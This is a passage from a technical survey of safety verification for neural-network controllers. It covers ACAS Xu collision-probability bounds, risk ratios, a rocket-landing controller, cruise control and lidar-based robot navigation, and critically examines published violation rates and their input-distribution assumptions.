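- The intruder accelerates upwards, accelerates downwards or keeps its vertical speed, each with a probability of one third. The accelerations are an eighth of gravity.
- The own aircraft responds to the previous advisory instead of the current one, which represents a delay of a second. After any advisory other than clear of conflict, it accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

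A network has infinitely many possible inputs, so Katz and colleagues cut the input space into cells and use a verifier to find every advisory that could occur in each one. They split cells with several possible advisories into smaller ones, which puts small cells along the borders between advisories and large ones elsewhere. Cells that are already in a collision get a probability of 1. For every other cell c, the bound is

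P(c) = max over advisories a possible in c of Σᵢ pᵢ · (largest P among the cells that outcome i can reach)

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations. Suppose that after some advisory there are three outcomes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the worst cells within reach have bounds of 1%, 2% and 20%. The bound for that advisory is 0.5% + 0.6% + 4%, or 5.1%. If another advisory is possible in the same cell and has a bound of 3%, the cell still gets 5.1%. Taking the worst case at both points makes the result an upper limit on the true probability.

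It also makes the result useless when the cells are too large. In a test with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, 340,000 cells gave a bound of 100% at 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. Splitting the cells whose possible successors had very different bounds reduced the bound to 37.2% with 2.3 million cells and 3.05% with 8.9 million. Also splitting cells with several possible advisories reduced it to 2.68% with 12 million.

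Solving the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. From 40 seconds out, the collision probability is below 4.73% if both aircraft start in level flight, and below 6.05% from any starting state. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending, the own aircraft at about 100 feet per second and the intruder at about 78, with the intruder about 660 feet lower. Simulations and a similar calculation for the original lookup table gave somewhat lower values with the same pattern.

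The 6.05% limit holds for each starting state, so unlike a violation rate, it doesn't depend on how often each vertical geometry occurs. But it does depend on the assumed accelerations, which Katz and colleagues describe as conservative. It also applies only to aircraft on course to lose horizontal separation, since the model has no encounters in which the intruder passes well to the side. The limit doesn't measure the benefit of the system, which would also require the probability of a collision without it.

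### How aviation states collision risk

Collision avoidance engineers usually measure that benefit in large simulations, with traffic generated by an *encounter model*, a statistical model of how aircraft fly when they come close to each other. In *Airspace Encounter Models for Estimating Collision Risk* (2010), Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory estimated such models from radar recordings of aircraft in US airspace. The models are Bayesian networks of quantities such as altitude, airspeed, vertical rate and turn rate, including their changes over time. Sampling from them produces new pairs of flight paths that resemble the recorded ones, with similar turns and changes of speed.

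Engineers then fly each encounter twice, with and without the system, and compute the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = P(collision with the system) ÷ P(collision without the system)

A ratio of 0.1 means that the system prevents nine in ten collisions. A ratio above 1 would mean that it causes more collisions than it prevents.

Unlike a collision rate, the risk ratio isn't affected by harmless encounters. Adding a million encounters in which the aircraft pass miles apart lowers the collision probabilities with and without the system by the same factor. Bak and Tran's uniform simulations had about 11 collisions per million encounters, but most of those encounters would have been harmless without the system. From about 62,000 feet, the 500-foot circle takes up 0.26% of all directions, so without advisories about 3,900 of every 1.5 million encounters would end in a collision. A simulation that checks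 once a second would detect roughly 3,000 of them. With the system there are 17, so the risk ratio is about 0.6%. This estimate assumes uniform starts, straight-flying intruders and perfect sensors, and the figure for real traffic could be very different.

Kyle Julian, Kochenderfer and Michael Owen tested the neural-network prototype on 1.5 million encounters drawn from distributions of actual manoeuvres, with sensor noise. Bak and Tran report that the probability of a collision was about 10⁻⁴. This is only the numerator of a risk ratio, and it is about nine times the rate in the uniform simulations of the same networks because the encounters, manoeuvres and sensor errors all differ. Bak and Tran add that such a figure does not distinguish collisions caused by noise from those caused by the system, whereas their own search finds collisions with perfect sensors.

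They also criticise the comparison with and without the system, because an average can hide collisions that the system causes. Suppose that 1,000 of a million encounters end in a collision without the system. With it, 40 of those collisions remain and 10 new ones occur. The risk ratio is an excellent 5%, but in 10 encounters the advisory led an aircraft into a collision it would otherwise have avoided. Reporting unresolved and induced collisions separately shows this and needs no extra simulations, since each encounter is already simulated both ways.

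### From a violation rate to a collision risk

A violation rate carries none of the information about time and consequences that a risk ratio requires. An identity from reinforcement learning, due to Sham Kakade and John Langford, shows what is missing. Take a network that copies a lookup table, and let q(s, a) be the probability of a collision if the aircraft follows advisory a for one second in state s and the table from then on. Then

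P(collision with the network) − P(collision with the table) = average of Σₜ [q(sₜ, network's advisory) − q(sₜ, table's advisory)]

where the sum runs over the seconds of an encounter, and the average is over encounters that the aircraft flies with the network. Seconds in which the two agree add nothing. A disagreement adds its effect on the chance of a collision, which can be negative if the network's advisory happens to be better.

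Computing this for ACAS Xu would take four ingredients:

- an encounter model, for the starting states and the intruder's behaviour
- a model of how the own aircraft and its pilot respond to advisories
- the states that the networks themselves lead to, usually from simulation
- the function q, which a calculation like that of Katz and colleagues could bound

Calculating a risk ratio also requires results for the same encounters without the system. Aviation safety requirements are often written as rates per flight hour; Clavière and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. To get such a rate, one would multiply the probability per encounter by the number of encounters per hour.

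The violating boxes from a verifier can still help with the third ingredient, because they show which states to count. For a single property, the extra risk per encounter is roughly

(seconds spent in the input region) × (violation rate) × (average density ratio over the violating inputs) × (extra collision probability per violation)

with the density ratio measured on the inputs that the policy produces. For network 2-7 and property 2, the violation rate is 2.65%. Suppose that one encounter in a million enters the region and stays for four seconds, that the density ratio is 1, and that every violation raises the collision probability by a full percentage point. The extra risk is then 4 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0265 × 0.01, or about 10⁻⁹ per encounter, compared with the 10⁻⁴ that Julian and colleagues measured for the whole system. Only the 2.65% in this product is a measured value, and the frequency of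 entering the region could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

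## A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, all describing the encounter. A controller that lands a simulated rocket has nine, three of which are its commands from the previous step. The extra inputs make the violation rate harder to bound. The three past commands also make a bound harder to interpret, because their values are set by the controller's own earlier outputs.

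### The rocket and its controller

In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) adapted the benchmark from Lunar Lander, a small simulation that researchers often use to test learning algorithms. Their version simulates landing the first stage of SpaceX's Falcon 9 upright on a moving barge.

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | position relative to the centre of the landing area |
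| v_x, v_y | horizontal and vertical velocity |
| θ | tilt of the rocket |
| ω | how fast the tilt is changing |
| F_E′, φ′, F_S′ | the controller's last three commands |

The three outputs are the next commands. F_E sets the main engine's power, from 0 to 1, and φ sets its angle, from −15 to 15 degrees. F_S controls the side thrusters near the top, from −1 (right thruster at full power) to 1 (left thruster at full power).

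The network has five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, a third as many units as an ACAS Xu network. A final tanh function limits each output to its range. Tanh preserves sign, so a verifier can check a rule about signs on the values just before the tanh and treat the rest as an ordinary ReLU network.

Yang and colleagues trained controllers by reinforcement learning, with 1,000 simulated landings each, and kept three that broke a safety property.

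### What the two tilt properties require

Property 1 applies when the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees to the right and is still rotating to the right, and neither the engine angle nor the side thrusters were pushing it further over at the last step. The controller must then use at least one of them to push it back. Property 2 is the mirror image for a rocket leaning to the left.

The property depends only on the signs of the two commands. A controller violates it by setting both very slightly wrong, although the rocket would barely react. Turning the engine a hundredth of a degree in the right direction is enough to satisfy it, even if the side thrusters fire at full power in the wrong direction. The property also doesn't depend on engine power, although turning an engine that is almost off has almost no effect.

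The property applies only if the last commands were correct or neutral. If the controller gives two wrong commands, they become the "last commands" at the next step, so the property no longer applies. A controller that pushes the wrong way for ten consecutive steps therefore violates the property only once, when it switches. The violation rate measures how readily the controller makes that switch, not how long it keeps pushing the wrong way.

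Position and velocity have no natural limits, so Yang and colleagues bound the input region by the range of values that the original controller visited during training. A single training flight at twice the usual speed would double the region's width along that velocity input. If the added half held no violations, the violation rate would halve with no change to the network.

### How much stays undecided

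The gap between the lower and upper bounds on a violation probability is the *undecided probability mass*, the total probability of the inputs that a verifier has not shown to be either violating or safe. Li and colleagues compared their regression-tree method with ProbStar on two controllers of this design, called 0 and 1, and reported the gap for each case.

| Controller and property | ProbStar, undecided | ProbStar, time | Regression trees, undecided | Regression trees, time |
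|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, property 1 | 71.5% | 141 s | 65.2% | 34 s |
| 0, property 2 | 83.2% | 225 s | 26.5% | 24 s |
| 1, property 1 | 55.4% | 225 s | 23.1% | 19 s |
| 1, property 2 | 35.7% | 117 s | 7.9% | 13 s |

The two ProbStar times of 225 seconds are identical to the millisecond, so one is probably a copying error. The regression trees do better in every case, but Li and colleagues chose the trees' settings by a search on controller 1 with property 1, which is also one of the test cases.

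The paper gives only the gaps between the lower and upper limits on the violation probability, not the limits themselves. The upper limit equals the lower limit plus the gap, so it can't be smaller than the gap. Even the best result in the table therefore can't show that the violation probability is below 7.9%, and for controller 0 with property 1 that figure is 65.2%.

ProbStar's limits don't show which controller has the lower violation rate either. On property 1, the gaps between the lower and upper limits for the two controllers add up to 127 percentage points. Both ranges must fit between 0 and 100%, so they overlap by at least 27 points. On property 2 they overlap by at least 19. The regression trees give narrower ranges that could be separate, but the gaps alone aren't enough to tell.

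Part of each gap may also come from probability outside the input box rather than from the network. With nine independent inputs, the box-based Gaussian that Goubault and Putot used for this benchmark has 2.4% of its probability outside the box. If Li and colleagues used the same distribution and counted that 2.4% as undecided, as they seem to have done for ACAS Xu, it makes up almost a third of their smallest gap.

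Random sampling would do far better here. It estimates the probability to within one percentage point in less than a second, whether the network has five inputs or nine.

### Why more inputs leave more undecided

A simple example shows how the share of boxes left undecided along the border between safe and violating inputs grows with the number of inputs. Suppose every input ranges from 0 to 1, and a violation occurs when the inputs add up to more than half of their largest possible sum. The violation rate is then 50% for any number of inputs. The table gives the share of the volume that stays undecided after cutting every input into equal parts and checking each box with a perfect verifier.

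| Parts per input | Five inputs: boxes | Undecided | Nine inputs: boxes | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 93.8% | 512 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 56.6% | 262,144 | 76.4% |
| 8 | 32,768 | 29.5% | 134 million | 43.4% |

With five inputs, 32,768 boxes leave less of the region undecided than 134 million boxes do with nine. This example is a hard case because all the inputs matter equally. If the border depended on only two or three of the nine, a good splitting rule would split only those. Li and colleagues still describe the growth with dimension as a weakness of their method, and they left the basic branch-and-bound method out of this test because they expected the number of boxes to explode.

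The stopping rule also contributes to the rocket's wider gaps. On ACAS Xu the method kept cutting until no undecided box had a probability above 10⁻⁵, but on the rocket it stopped at 10⁻³. Under a uniform distribution, ten halvings of the input region bring a box's probability below 10⁻³, which is about one cut per input for nine inputs. Reaching 10⁻⁵ takes 17 halvings, or three to four cuts per input for five inputs. Cutting nine inputs that finely would take about 30 halvings and produce boxes with a probability of about one in a billion. The gaps for ACAS Xu were 1.5 to 7.6 points, so the rocket's wider gaps come from both the extra inputs and the coarser threshold. A longer run would separate the two effects, and with run times of 13 to 34 seconds there was time for one.

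ProbStar's undecided mass comes from its cut-off, which was also 10⁻³ here. At most 1,000 sets can meet this cut-off, since their probabilities add up to at most 1.

*StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues), the paper on the tool that contains ProbStar, gives figures for a five-input case, ACAS Xu network 1-6 with property 2. The network splits the input region into 376,352 sets with an average probability of less than three in a million. Discarding sets with a probability below 10⁻⁵ leaves 4,874 sets but raises the upper limit on the violation probability from 0.0009% to 5.4%.

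Goubault and Putot list 0.002% instead of 0.0009%, and Tran and colleagues got only 0.00004% from ten million random inputs. All three figures are far below 5.4%.

### Exact answers to the yes-or-no question

Yang and colleagues got exact answers for controllers of the same size. Like ProbStar without a cut-off, their method follows the on-off patterns of the ReLUs, but it drops branches that a quick estimate shows are safe. One of their controllers broke property 1 but satisfied property 2 everywhere, so its violation rate on property 2 was exactly zero.

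They then used the violating sets to repair the controllers. The simulator started new training flights from violating states, and each wrong command carried a 30-point penalty. After every round, they ran the verifier again to check for violations. All 15 repair attempts (five for each controller) ended with both properties proved, after two to six rounds and 5 to 44 minutes. The average reward over 1,000 test flights rose in 11 attempts and fell in four, by 16.5% in the worst case. Fixing one property sometimes temporarily broke the other.

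A repaired controller has a violation probability of zero under every distribution on the region, so no one has to assume how often each input occurs. This makes a proof of zero much more useful than tight bounds on a nonzero probability.

Yang and colleagues didn't track how the violating share of the input region shrank during the lander's repair because, they write, sampling "does not work well for high dimensional input space". The error of a random estimate doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so the problem was more likely that violations were too rare to show up in their samples. If so, the true rates could be tiny even where a verifier leaves most of the probability undecided.

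### Inputs that depend on each other

Both the uniform distribution and the box-based Gaussian treat the nine inputs as independent. For a landing rocket they clearly aren't.

Velocity is the rate of change of position, and ω is the rate of change of tilt. A leaning rocket with its engine on accelerates sideways, so tilt and horizontal velocity tend to be correlated. A working controller also slows the rocket as it descends, but the box includes every combination of height and speed, even the fastest fall seen in training at one metre above the deck. Some of those combinations probably occurred in early training flights, before the controller had learned to land.

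The three past commands depend on the other inputs even more tightly. The network computed the most recent one from the state one step before. If the network's output did not depend on its past commands, six numbers would determine all nine inputs. The possible inputs would then form a six-dimensional surface with zero volume in the nine-dimensional box. A network could violate the property everywhere on that surface and still have a violation rate of practically zero, and no finite density ratio would relate that rate to the probability of a violation in flight. The real network's output does depend on its past commands, so some possible inputs may lie off such a surface, but there is no reason to expect them to fill the box.

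Another reason to doubt the box-based Gaussian for the past commands is that it gives little probability to commands near full power. In the region of property 1, the last side-thruster command lies between −1 and 0. The Gaussian is centred on −0.5 and gives only 0.2% of its probability to commands within 0.05 of full power (−1), compared with 5% under the uniform distribution. Learned controllers often tend to fire their thrusters at full power, which would make such inputs common.

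The violation rate can be far from what happens in flight, as an invented example with two inputs shows. The tilt ranges from 6 to 20 degrees to the left, and the last corrective command ranges from 0 to 1. The controller wrongly pushes in the opposite direction when the tilt is above 13 degrees and the last command was below 0.5. These conditions cover half of each range, so the violation rate is 25%. Every flight starts with a small tilt, which changes by at most one degree between commands.

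- Outside the flaw, a strong controller gives a command of tilt ÷ 20. When the tilt first passes 13 degrees, it was at least 12 degrees one step earlier, so the last command was at least 0.6. The flight never reaches the flaw, and the probability of a violation is zero.
- A weak controller gives a command of tilt ÷ 40. When the tilt first passes 13 degrees, the last command was at most 0.325. Every flight that tilts this far hits the flaw.

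The two controllers violate the property on the same set of inputs, so both have a violation rate of 25%. But one never violates it in flight, while the other does so on every flight that passes 13 degrees.

The tools can handle some correlation between inputs. A ProbStar set, as Tran defines it, can have any covariance matrix, and Li and colleagues can align their boxes with a correlated Gaussian if no input is an exact linear function of the others. Either approach could represent a tendency for tilt and sideways speed to rise together. Neither can represent inputs that lie on a curved surface, or a rule such as "the last command was −1 whenever the tilt exceeded 10 degrees".

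Simulated flights include all of these dependences automatically. Yang and colleagues flew 1,000 test landings per controller to measure the reward, and they could have counted violations in the same flights with almost no extra work. If none of the 1,000 landings contained a violation, fewer than 0.5% of landings would contain one, with 99% confidence. This bound would apply only to the simulator's starting states and its model of the rocket.

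### Controllers with fewer inputs

Yang and colleagues also mapped the violating inputs of HorizontalCAS, an open-source relative of ACAS Xu with five inputs and 300 ReLUs per network. Of the 45 networks they trained, 11 broke at least one of three properties. For each repair, the exact analysis took 3 to 62 seconds in total across all intermediate versions of the network. It took 2 to 17 minutes for the lander, which has a third of the units but four more inputs. The comparison is loose because the regions and the number of rounds differ. With five inputs, they could also estimate the violating share by sampling. It shrank to zero during the repair for the two networks they followed.

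Two of the three HorizontalCAS properties appear to be backwards. Like properties 3 and 4 of ACAS Xu, they forbid "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score when the intruder is close ahead. But HorizontalCAS picks the advisory with the highest score, so "clear of conflict" should score lowest when another aircraft is that close. Some of the 11 networks may therefore have failed because they ranked the advisories correctly. The repair probably did little harm, since it only had to move "clear of conflict" from fifth place to fourth.

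The physics of driving determines which inputs a cruise controller receives. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) includes a cruise controller among the 12 benchmarks of an annual competition for closed-loop verifiers. It has five inputs: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. The set speed and time gap are constants, so only three inputs vary, and the distance changes at the relative speed. If all five were drawn independently, almost none of the combinations would match real driving. The benchmark instead starts from a small box of states, with the cars 79 to 100 metres apart, and computes later states from the equations of motion. The car ahead brakes, and the controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds.

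Tran and colleagues ran the competition's cruise-control system with a Gaussian distribution over the starting states. For horizons of 10 to 50 steps, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of satisfying a safety rule were both 0.9512 and took 2 to 29 seconds to compute. The undecided probability was zero to four decimals, compared with 8 to 83% for the lander.

The 4.9% missing from the 0.9512 is almost certainly the part of the Gaussian outside the starting box. The benchmark varies four starting values, and the probability that four independent Gaussians all fall within 2.5 standard deviations of their means is 0.9876⁴, or 0.9512. The 4.9% shouldn't be read as a chance of failure, because a rival method in the same comparison found that the rule holds with a wide margin from every starting state.

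For another rule on a cruise-control system, Tran gives tight bounds on the probability that the cars come too close and stay too close for five more steps. The probability is about 3 in a billion within 10 steps, 1.90 to 1.91% within 20 and 1.21 to 1.25% within 30. The last two figures can't both be right if the runs differ only in length, because anything that happens within 20 steps also happens within 30. Narrow bounds mean that the computation left little undecided, but the set-up could still be wrong.

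StarV can't do the same calculation for the lander because it analyzes closed loops only when the vehicle's equations are linear. A rocket's equations are nonlinear because its thrust changes direction as it tilts.

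## Robot navigation from distance sensors

The rocket controller's inputs depend on each other partly because they include its own past commands. The inputs of a robot that steers by distance sensors also depend on each other, because several sensors often measure the same wall. Such robots have more inputs than the rocket controller, up to 23 in the studies below.

In *mapless navigation*, a robot has to reach a target without a map and without hitting anything. It receives the target's direction and distance, and its lidar measures the distance to the nearest object along a few fixed laser beams. At each step, a small neural network turns these numbers into a movement. Researchers train the network, called a policy, by reinforcement learning in simulation. Much of the work comes from the University of Verona and its collaborators, and most of it concerns the Turtlebot3, a small wheeled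 robot.

The studies differ in the number of inputs:

- Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, use 9 inputs: seven distance readings, 30 degrees apart across the front half of the robot, and the target's angle and distance. The policy chooses between going forward, turning left and turning right.
- Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, use 13 inputs, of which 11 are distance readings.
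- The ε-ProVe study by Marzari and colleagues includes three navigation networks with 22 inputs and five actions.
- Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use 23 inputs. The 21 distance readings cover the full circle, and the policy has six actions.

### Writing "don't drive into it" as a property

Marchesini and colleagues scale each distance reading to the range from 0 to 1. Their property for an obstacle ahead is

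x₅ between 0 and 0.05, every other input anywhere in its range ⟹ the action is not "forward"

where x₅ is the reading straight ahead. They measured 0.05 as the smallest distance at which a robot at full speed can still turn away. Two similar properties forbid turning left when an obstacle is close on the left, and turning right when one is close on the right. Each input region takes up 5% of the whole input domain, compared with about one part in 5,000 for property 2 of ACAS Xu.

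Amir and colleagues add the condition that a policy breaks a collision property only if it drives forward into an obstacle when a turn would have been safe. They check 30 degrees to either side as well as straight ahead, because the robot's body would hit obstacles at those angles too.

Policies that output a speed instead of choosing an action need a different rule. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy breaks the front-obstacle property if the reading ahead, minus 0.17, is less than 0.015 times its first output. The 0.17 is probably the room the robot's body needs, and the product is probably the distance it covers in one step. The paper's appendix states that such rules can't guarantee absolute safety for this task. Each rule covers only one step, so it doesn't rule out a move that looks safe but leaves the robot trapped a few steps later.

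### The published rates

In 2021, Davide Corsi, Enrico Marchesini and Alessandro Farinelli introduced ProVe, a verifier that computes exact violation rates for policies like these. Marchesini and colleagues ran it on ten policies saved at random points during training and compared it with random sampling.

| Property | ProVe | 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| obstacle ahead | 81.48% | 81.17% |
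| obstacle on the left | 73.9% | 73.65% |
| obstacle on the right | 74.2% | 73.68% |
| time, on average | 157 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

Sampling again matches the exact answer with a tiny fraction of the computation. The rates are odd, though, because they add up to 230%. The three regions differ only in which reading has to be small, and a policy chooses one action per scan, so the rates would add up to at most 100% if that choice didn't depend on which reading was small. Either these half-trained policies steered towards nearby obstacles, or the table lists something other than the rates the formula defines.

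The unit of the violation rates for fully trained policies is unclear. For obstacles that don't move, Marchesini and colleagues list 0.25, 0.49 and 0.50 for a policy trained without any safety penalty. The table in the 23-input study has similar values, labelled as percentages in the caption. The values may instead be fractions, which would make these three 25%, 49% and 50%. If so, penalising violations instead of collisions during training lowers the average rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, close to the 2.2 and 4.6 points that Marchesini and colleagues found by sampling. But the three fractions again add up to more than 100%. The unit doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the same table.

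The ε-ProVe study gives clearer figures for a region with an obstacle in a dangerous position. A million random samples give violation rates of 32.4%, 0% and 44.1% for its three networks, and the boxes from ε-ProVe give upper limits of 35.3%, 0% and 47.1%. VeriNet, a conventional verifier, confirmed that the second network has no violations. ε-ProVe took 61 and 76 seconds on the two networks with violations, compared with at most 28 seconds on an ACAS Xu network.

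ε-ProVe cuts a box at most 18 times, so in every box at least four of the 22 inputs keep their full range. It still gets within 3 points of the sampled rate, which suggests that the border between safe and violating scans depends mostly on a few inputs. The choice of cuts matters more than it did for ACAS Xu. When Marzari and colleagues chose the input for each cut at random, the method had not finished the third network after five minutes.

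Some older papers define the violation rate differently. In *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (2021), it is the percentage of a set of properties that a network breaks, not a measure of volume.

### Using the rate as a training signal

Reinforcement learning usually teaches safety through a cost of 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. The robot must collide many times to learn from this signal, which also doesn't show whether a near miss was close. Marchesini and colleagues replace it with a local violation rate:

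1. Check whether the current scan lies in the region of any safety property.
2. If it does, draw random inputs from that region and run the policy on them.
3. Subtract the share of unsafe choices from the reward.

The method therefore penalizes the robot for what it would do in similar situations, even if it doesn't collide this time. If the robot does collide, the method adds a new property with a small box around the scan and the action that caused the collision.

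Marzari and colleagues extend this in the 23-input study with CROP, a method that collects its properties during training. After each collision, CROP takes the scan from one step earlier, draws a small box next to it, and forbids, within that box, the action the robot took at that step. It merges boxes that describe similar dangers. Two boxes stay separate if a reading is dangerously small in one and differs by more than 0.1 in the other. CROP empties its collection at the start of every episode, so the penalty reflects only recent mistakes.

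### Rates and collisions

Both papers report exact violation rates for policies trained with several methods, along with collision counts in an arena the policies had not seen. All methods build on PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. "Collision limit" stands for Lagrangian PPO, which adjusts its penalty during training to keep collisions below a set number. The violation rates are the papers' published sums over three properties in the 13-input study and five in the 23-input study.

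| Inputs | Training method | Rates, fixed obstacles | Rates, moving obstacles | Targets reached | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | no penalty | 1.24 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| 13 | penalty per collision | 1.21 | 0.44 | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| 13 | violation penalty | 1.11 | 0.31 | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| 13 | collision limit | 1.21 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 18.2 |
| 23 | penalty per collision | 2.58 | 2.17 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
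| 23 | violation penalty | 1.89 | 1.83 | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| 23 | CROP | 1.74 | 1.66 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 23 | collision limit | 2.22 | 2.03 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

In the 13-input study, the four methods rank in the same order by violation rate for moving obstacles as they do by collisions. This is encouraging, but with only four methods, a random order would match one time in 24. The violation rate also doesn't account for how much the robot moves. The policies with a collision limit reach few targets and have 7.3 collisions per target reached, compared with 5.2 for policies without any penalty and 2.3 for policies with the violation penalty.

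In the 23-input study, three of the four methods again rank in the same order by violation rate and by collisions. The violation penalty has the second-lowest violation rates but averages 84.9 collisions, about 35 times as many as the penalty per collision. Marzari and colleagues don't comment on this. These policies may collide in situations the five properties don't cover, such as when moving obstacles come from behind. The simulated robots can also drive through obstacles, so a robot that stays inside one may add a collision at every step. If the figure isn't a misprint, a policy can have a low violation rate on the five properties and still collide often.

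Both papers also list a "mean violation" for the unseen arena, and it closely follows the number of collisions. In the 23-input study, for example, the mean violation is 79.7 and the number of collisions is 84.9. This is weak evidence for a link between violations and collisions, because the mean violation mostly counts collisions a second time. CROP calculates the violation only after a collision, and the method in the 13-input study adds a property around each collision.

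Marzari and colleagues also misread a drop of 5.87 percentage points in the sampled rate as 11,740 fewer collisions. The rate comes from about 200,000 random inputs, so the 11,740 are sampled scans on which the policy chose better, and no simulated robot collided at any of them. Marchesini and colleagues convert their own rates in the same way but accurately call the result "unsafe policy decisions".

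There is less evidence from real robots. Both papers come with videos of the Turtlebot3, but neither reports how often it collided. The closest comparison with numbers is *Case Study* (2019), which verifies how a small lidar-steered racing car moves over time instead of computing a violation rate. Roughly 10% of the real runs were unsafe, at ten runs for each network, when most reflective surfaces in the hallway were covered. The car crashed more often when they were uncovered because several lidar beams failed at once.

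### Choosing among 780 policies

Amir and colleagues used verification to choose between policies that looked equally good. They trained policies with three algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept 260 from each, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training. They then used Marabou, a yes-or-no verifier, to check three collision properties and three loop properties.

A robot can get stuck in a loop because its policy always outputs the same action for the same input. If the robot turns right and then left, it faces the same way as before, receives the same scan, and repeats the two turns forever. To find such loops, the verifier has to link consecutive scans. Amir and colleagues made each turn exactly 30 degrees, the angle between neighbouring beams, so a turn shifts the readings by one place and adds only one new value.

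| Algorithm | Policies | Break a collision property | Can alternate left and right forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Reinforce | 260 | 256 | 145 |
| PPO | 260 | 236 | 214 |

Only 28 policies passed all the collision checks, and only two, both trained with PPO, passed all six. For these two, Amir and colleagues computed how close an obstacle could be before the policy stopped driving forward. One policy needed half as much room as the other, so it is likely to find shorter routes.

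A gradient-based search, which needs less compute, found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations. Anyone selecting policies by that search alone would have accepted many flawed ones. Amir and colleagues also ran flawed policies on a real Turtlebot and saw the predicted behaviour, but they don't report how often it occurs in normal driving.

Each of the 780 policies succeeded in at least 96% of its training episodes, so at most 4% ended in a collision or any other failure. Yet 752 of them violate at least one collision property. A yes-or-no verifier can identify the 28 policies that never violate one, but it can't rank the other 752. A violation rate could rank them, provided that it is measured over a region that represents the scans the robot might receive.

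### Scans that no ordinary room produces

The region of the front-obstacle property lets the other ten readings take any values, independently of each other. Real readings aren't independent. Suppose that three neighbouring beams, 30 degrees apart, hit the same straight wall. The outer two readings then determine the middle one:

1 ÷ r₁ + 1 ÷ r₃ = 2 cos(30°) ÷ r₂

If the outer readings are 0.40 and 0.80 metres, the middle one must be 0.46 metres. Any other value means that the middle beam hit something other than the wall. Two readings from a wall determine all the others from that wall.

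Almost any scan is possible in principle, because someone could place a thin post at the right distance on each beam, but few rooms contain a separate narrow object on every beam. An object 18 centimetres ahead that only the front beam detects must be narrower than about 21 centimetres if the beams are 30 degrees apart, and narrower than 11 centimetres with 21 beams around the full circle.

A rough calculation shows that ordinary scans quickly become rare as the number of readings n grows. Suppose the robot sees k flat surfaces, and each reading may differ from the distance expected for its surface by up to 5% of the sensor's range. Two readings per surface can take any value, and each of the others must fall within a window that covers at most a tenth of the range. A circle of n readings can be divided into k groups of neighbouring readings in C(n, k) ways, so the share of uniformly random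 scans that fit k surfaces is at most C(n, k) × 0.1^(n − 2k).

| Surfaces in view | 7 readings | 11 readings | 21 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 480 trillion |
| 3 | no limit | 1 in 600 | 1 in 750 billion |
| 5 | no limit | no limit | 1 in 4.9 million |

The objection matters little with seven readings, because a room with three surfaces could produce a large share of all scans, but with 21 readings even a fairly cluttered room produces almost none of them. A violation rate over the 21-reading region is therefore an average over scans that the robot will almost never receive and that did not occur in the policy's training. The bound from the density ratio, which already grows with each added input, does not help, because the scans from a few flat surfaces take up almost none of the region's volume.

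The navigation studies don't report how much this changes their rates, but a similar problem in a related system gives some idea. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) studies policies that move through small grids and carry a memory of 4 to 12 numbers from step to step. Most possible memories never arise from any sequence of moves. Marzari and Marchesini trained a classifier to recognise the memories that arose in training. They then estimated how often the policy drives into an obstacle, once with all random memories and once with only the 11% to 13% that the classifier accepted.

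| Grid | All random memories | Realistic memories only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% |

The unrealistic memories inflate the rate by factors of 17, 1.6 and 6, so no fixed correction would work. On the smallest grid, they account for about 99% of the violations found. For the two smaller grids, an exact verifier using the same classifier gave rates of 1.43% and 13.01%, which confirms the filtered estimates to the extent that the classifier is right. Distance readings may behave differently, and the method currently handles only systems with finitely many states and observations.

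### Ranking policies on a hazardous region

The violation rate may still help in choosing between policies, even if it isn't the probability of a mistake. Every scan in the region has an obstacle dangerously close, so every violation is a bad decision, and all the policies are evaluated on the same scans. On this view, a policy with a lower rate is probably safer, even though the scans are artificial.

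Amir and colleagues give a further reason not to exclude strange scans, which is that a robot without a map "can encounter any possible obstacle configuration". Real sensors also produce scans that no arrangement of walls explains. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how metal surfaces reflect the beams of a racing car's lidar, which then reports gaps where there are walls. Such faults caused crashes in the hallway tests, so a region limited to geometrically correct scans would leave out some of the most dangerous ones. But a reflection usually affects a few beams, whereas a random scan is wrong on nearly all of them.

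The ranking is reliable only if the candidates make their mistakes in similar places. In the memory experiment, the policies for the 4 × 4 grid look slightly worse than those for the 8 × 8 grid over all random memories, but over realistic memories the 8 × 8 policies are about nine times as bad. These policies solve different tasks, so this is a harsher test of the ranking than comparing two policies for the same robot.

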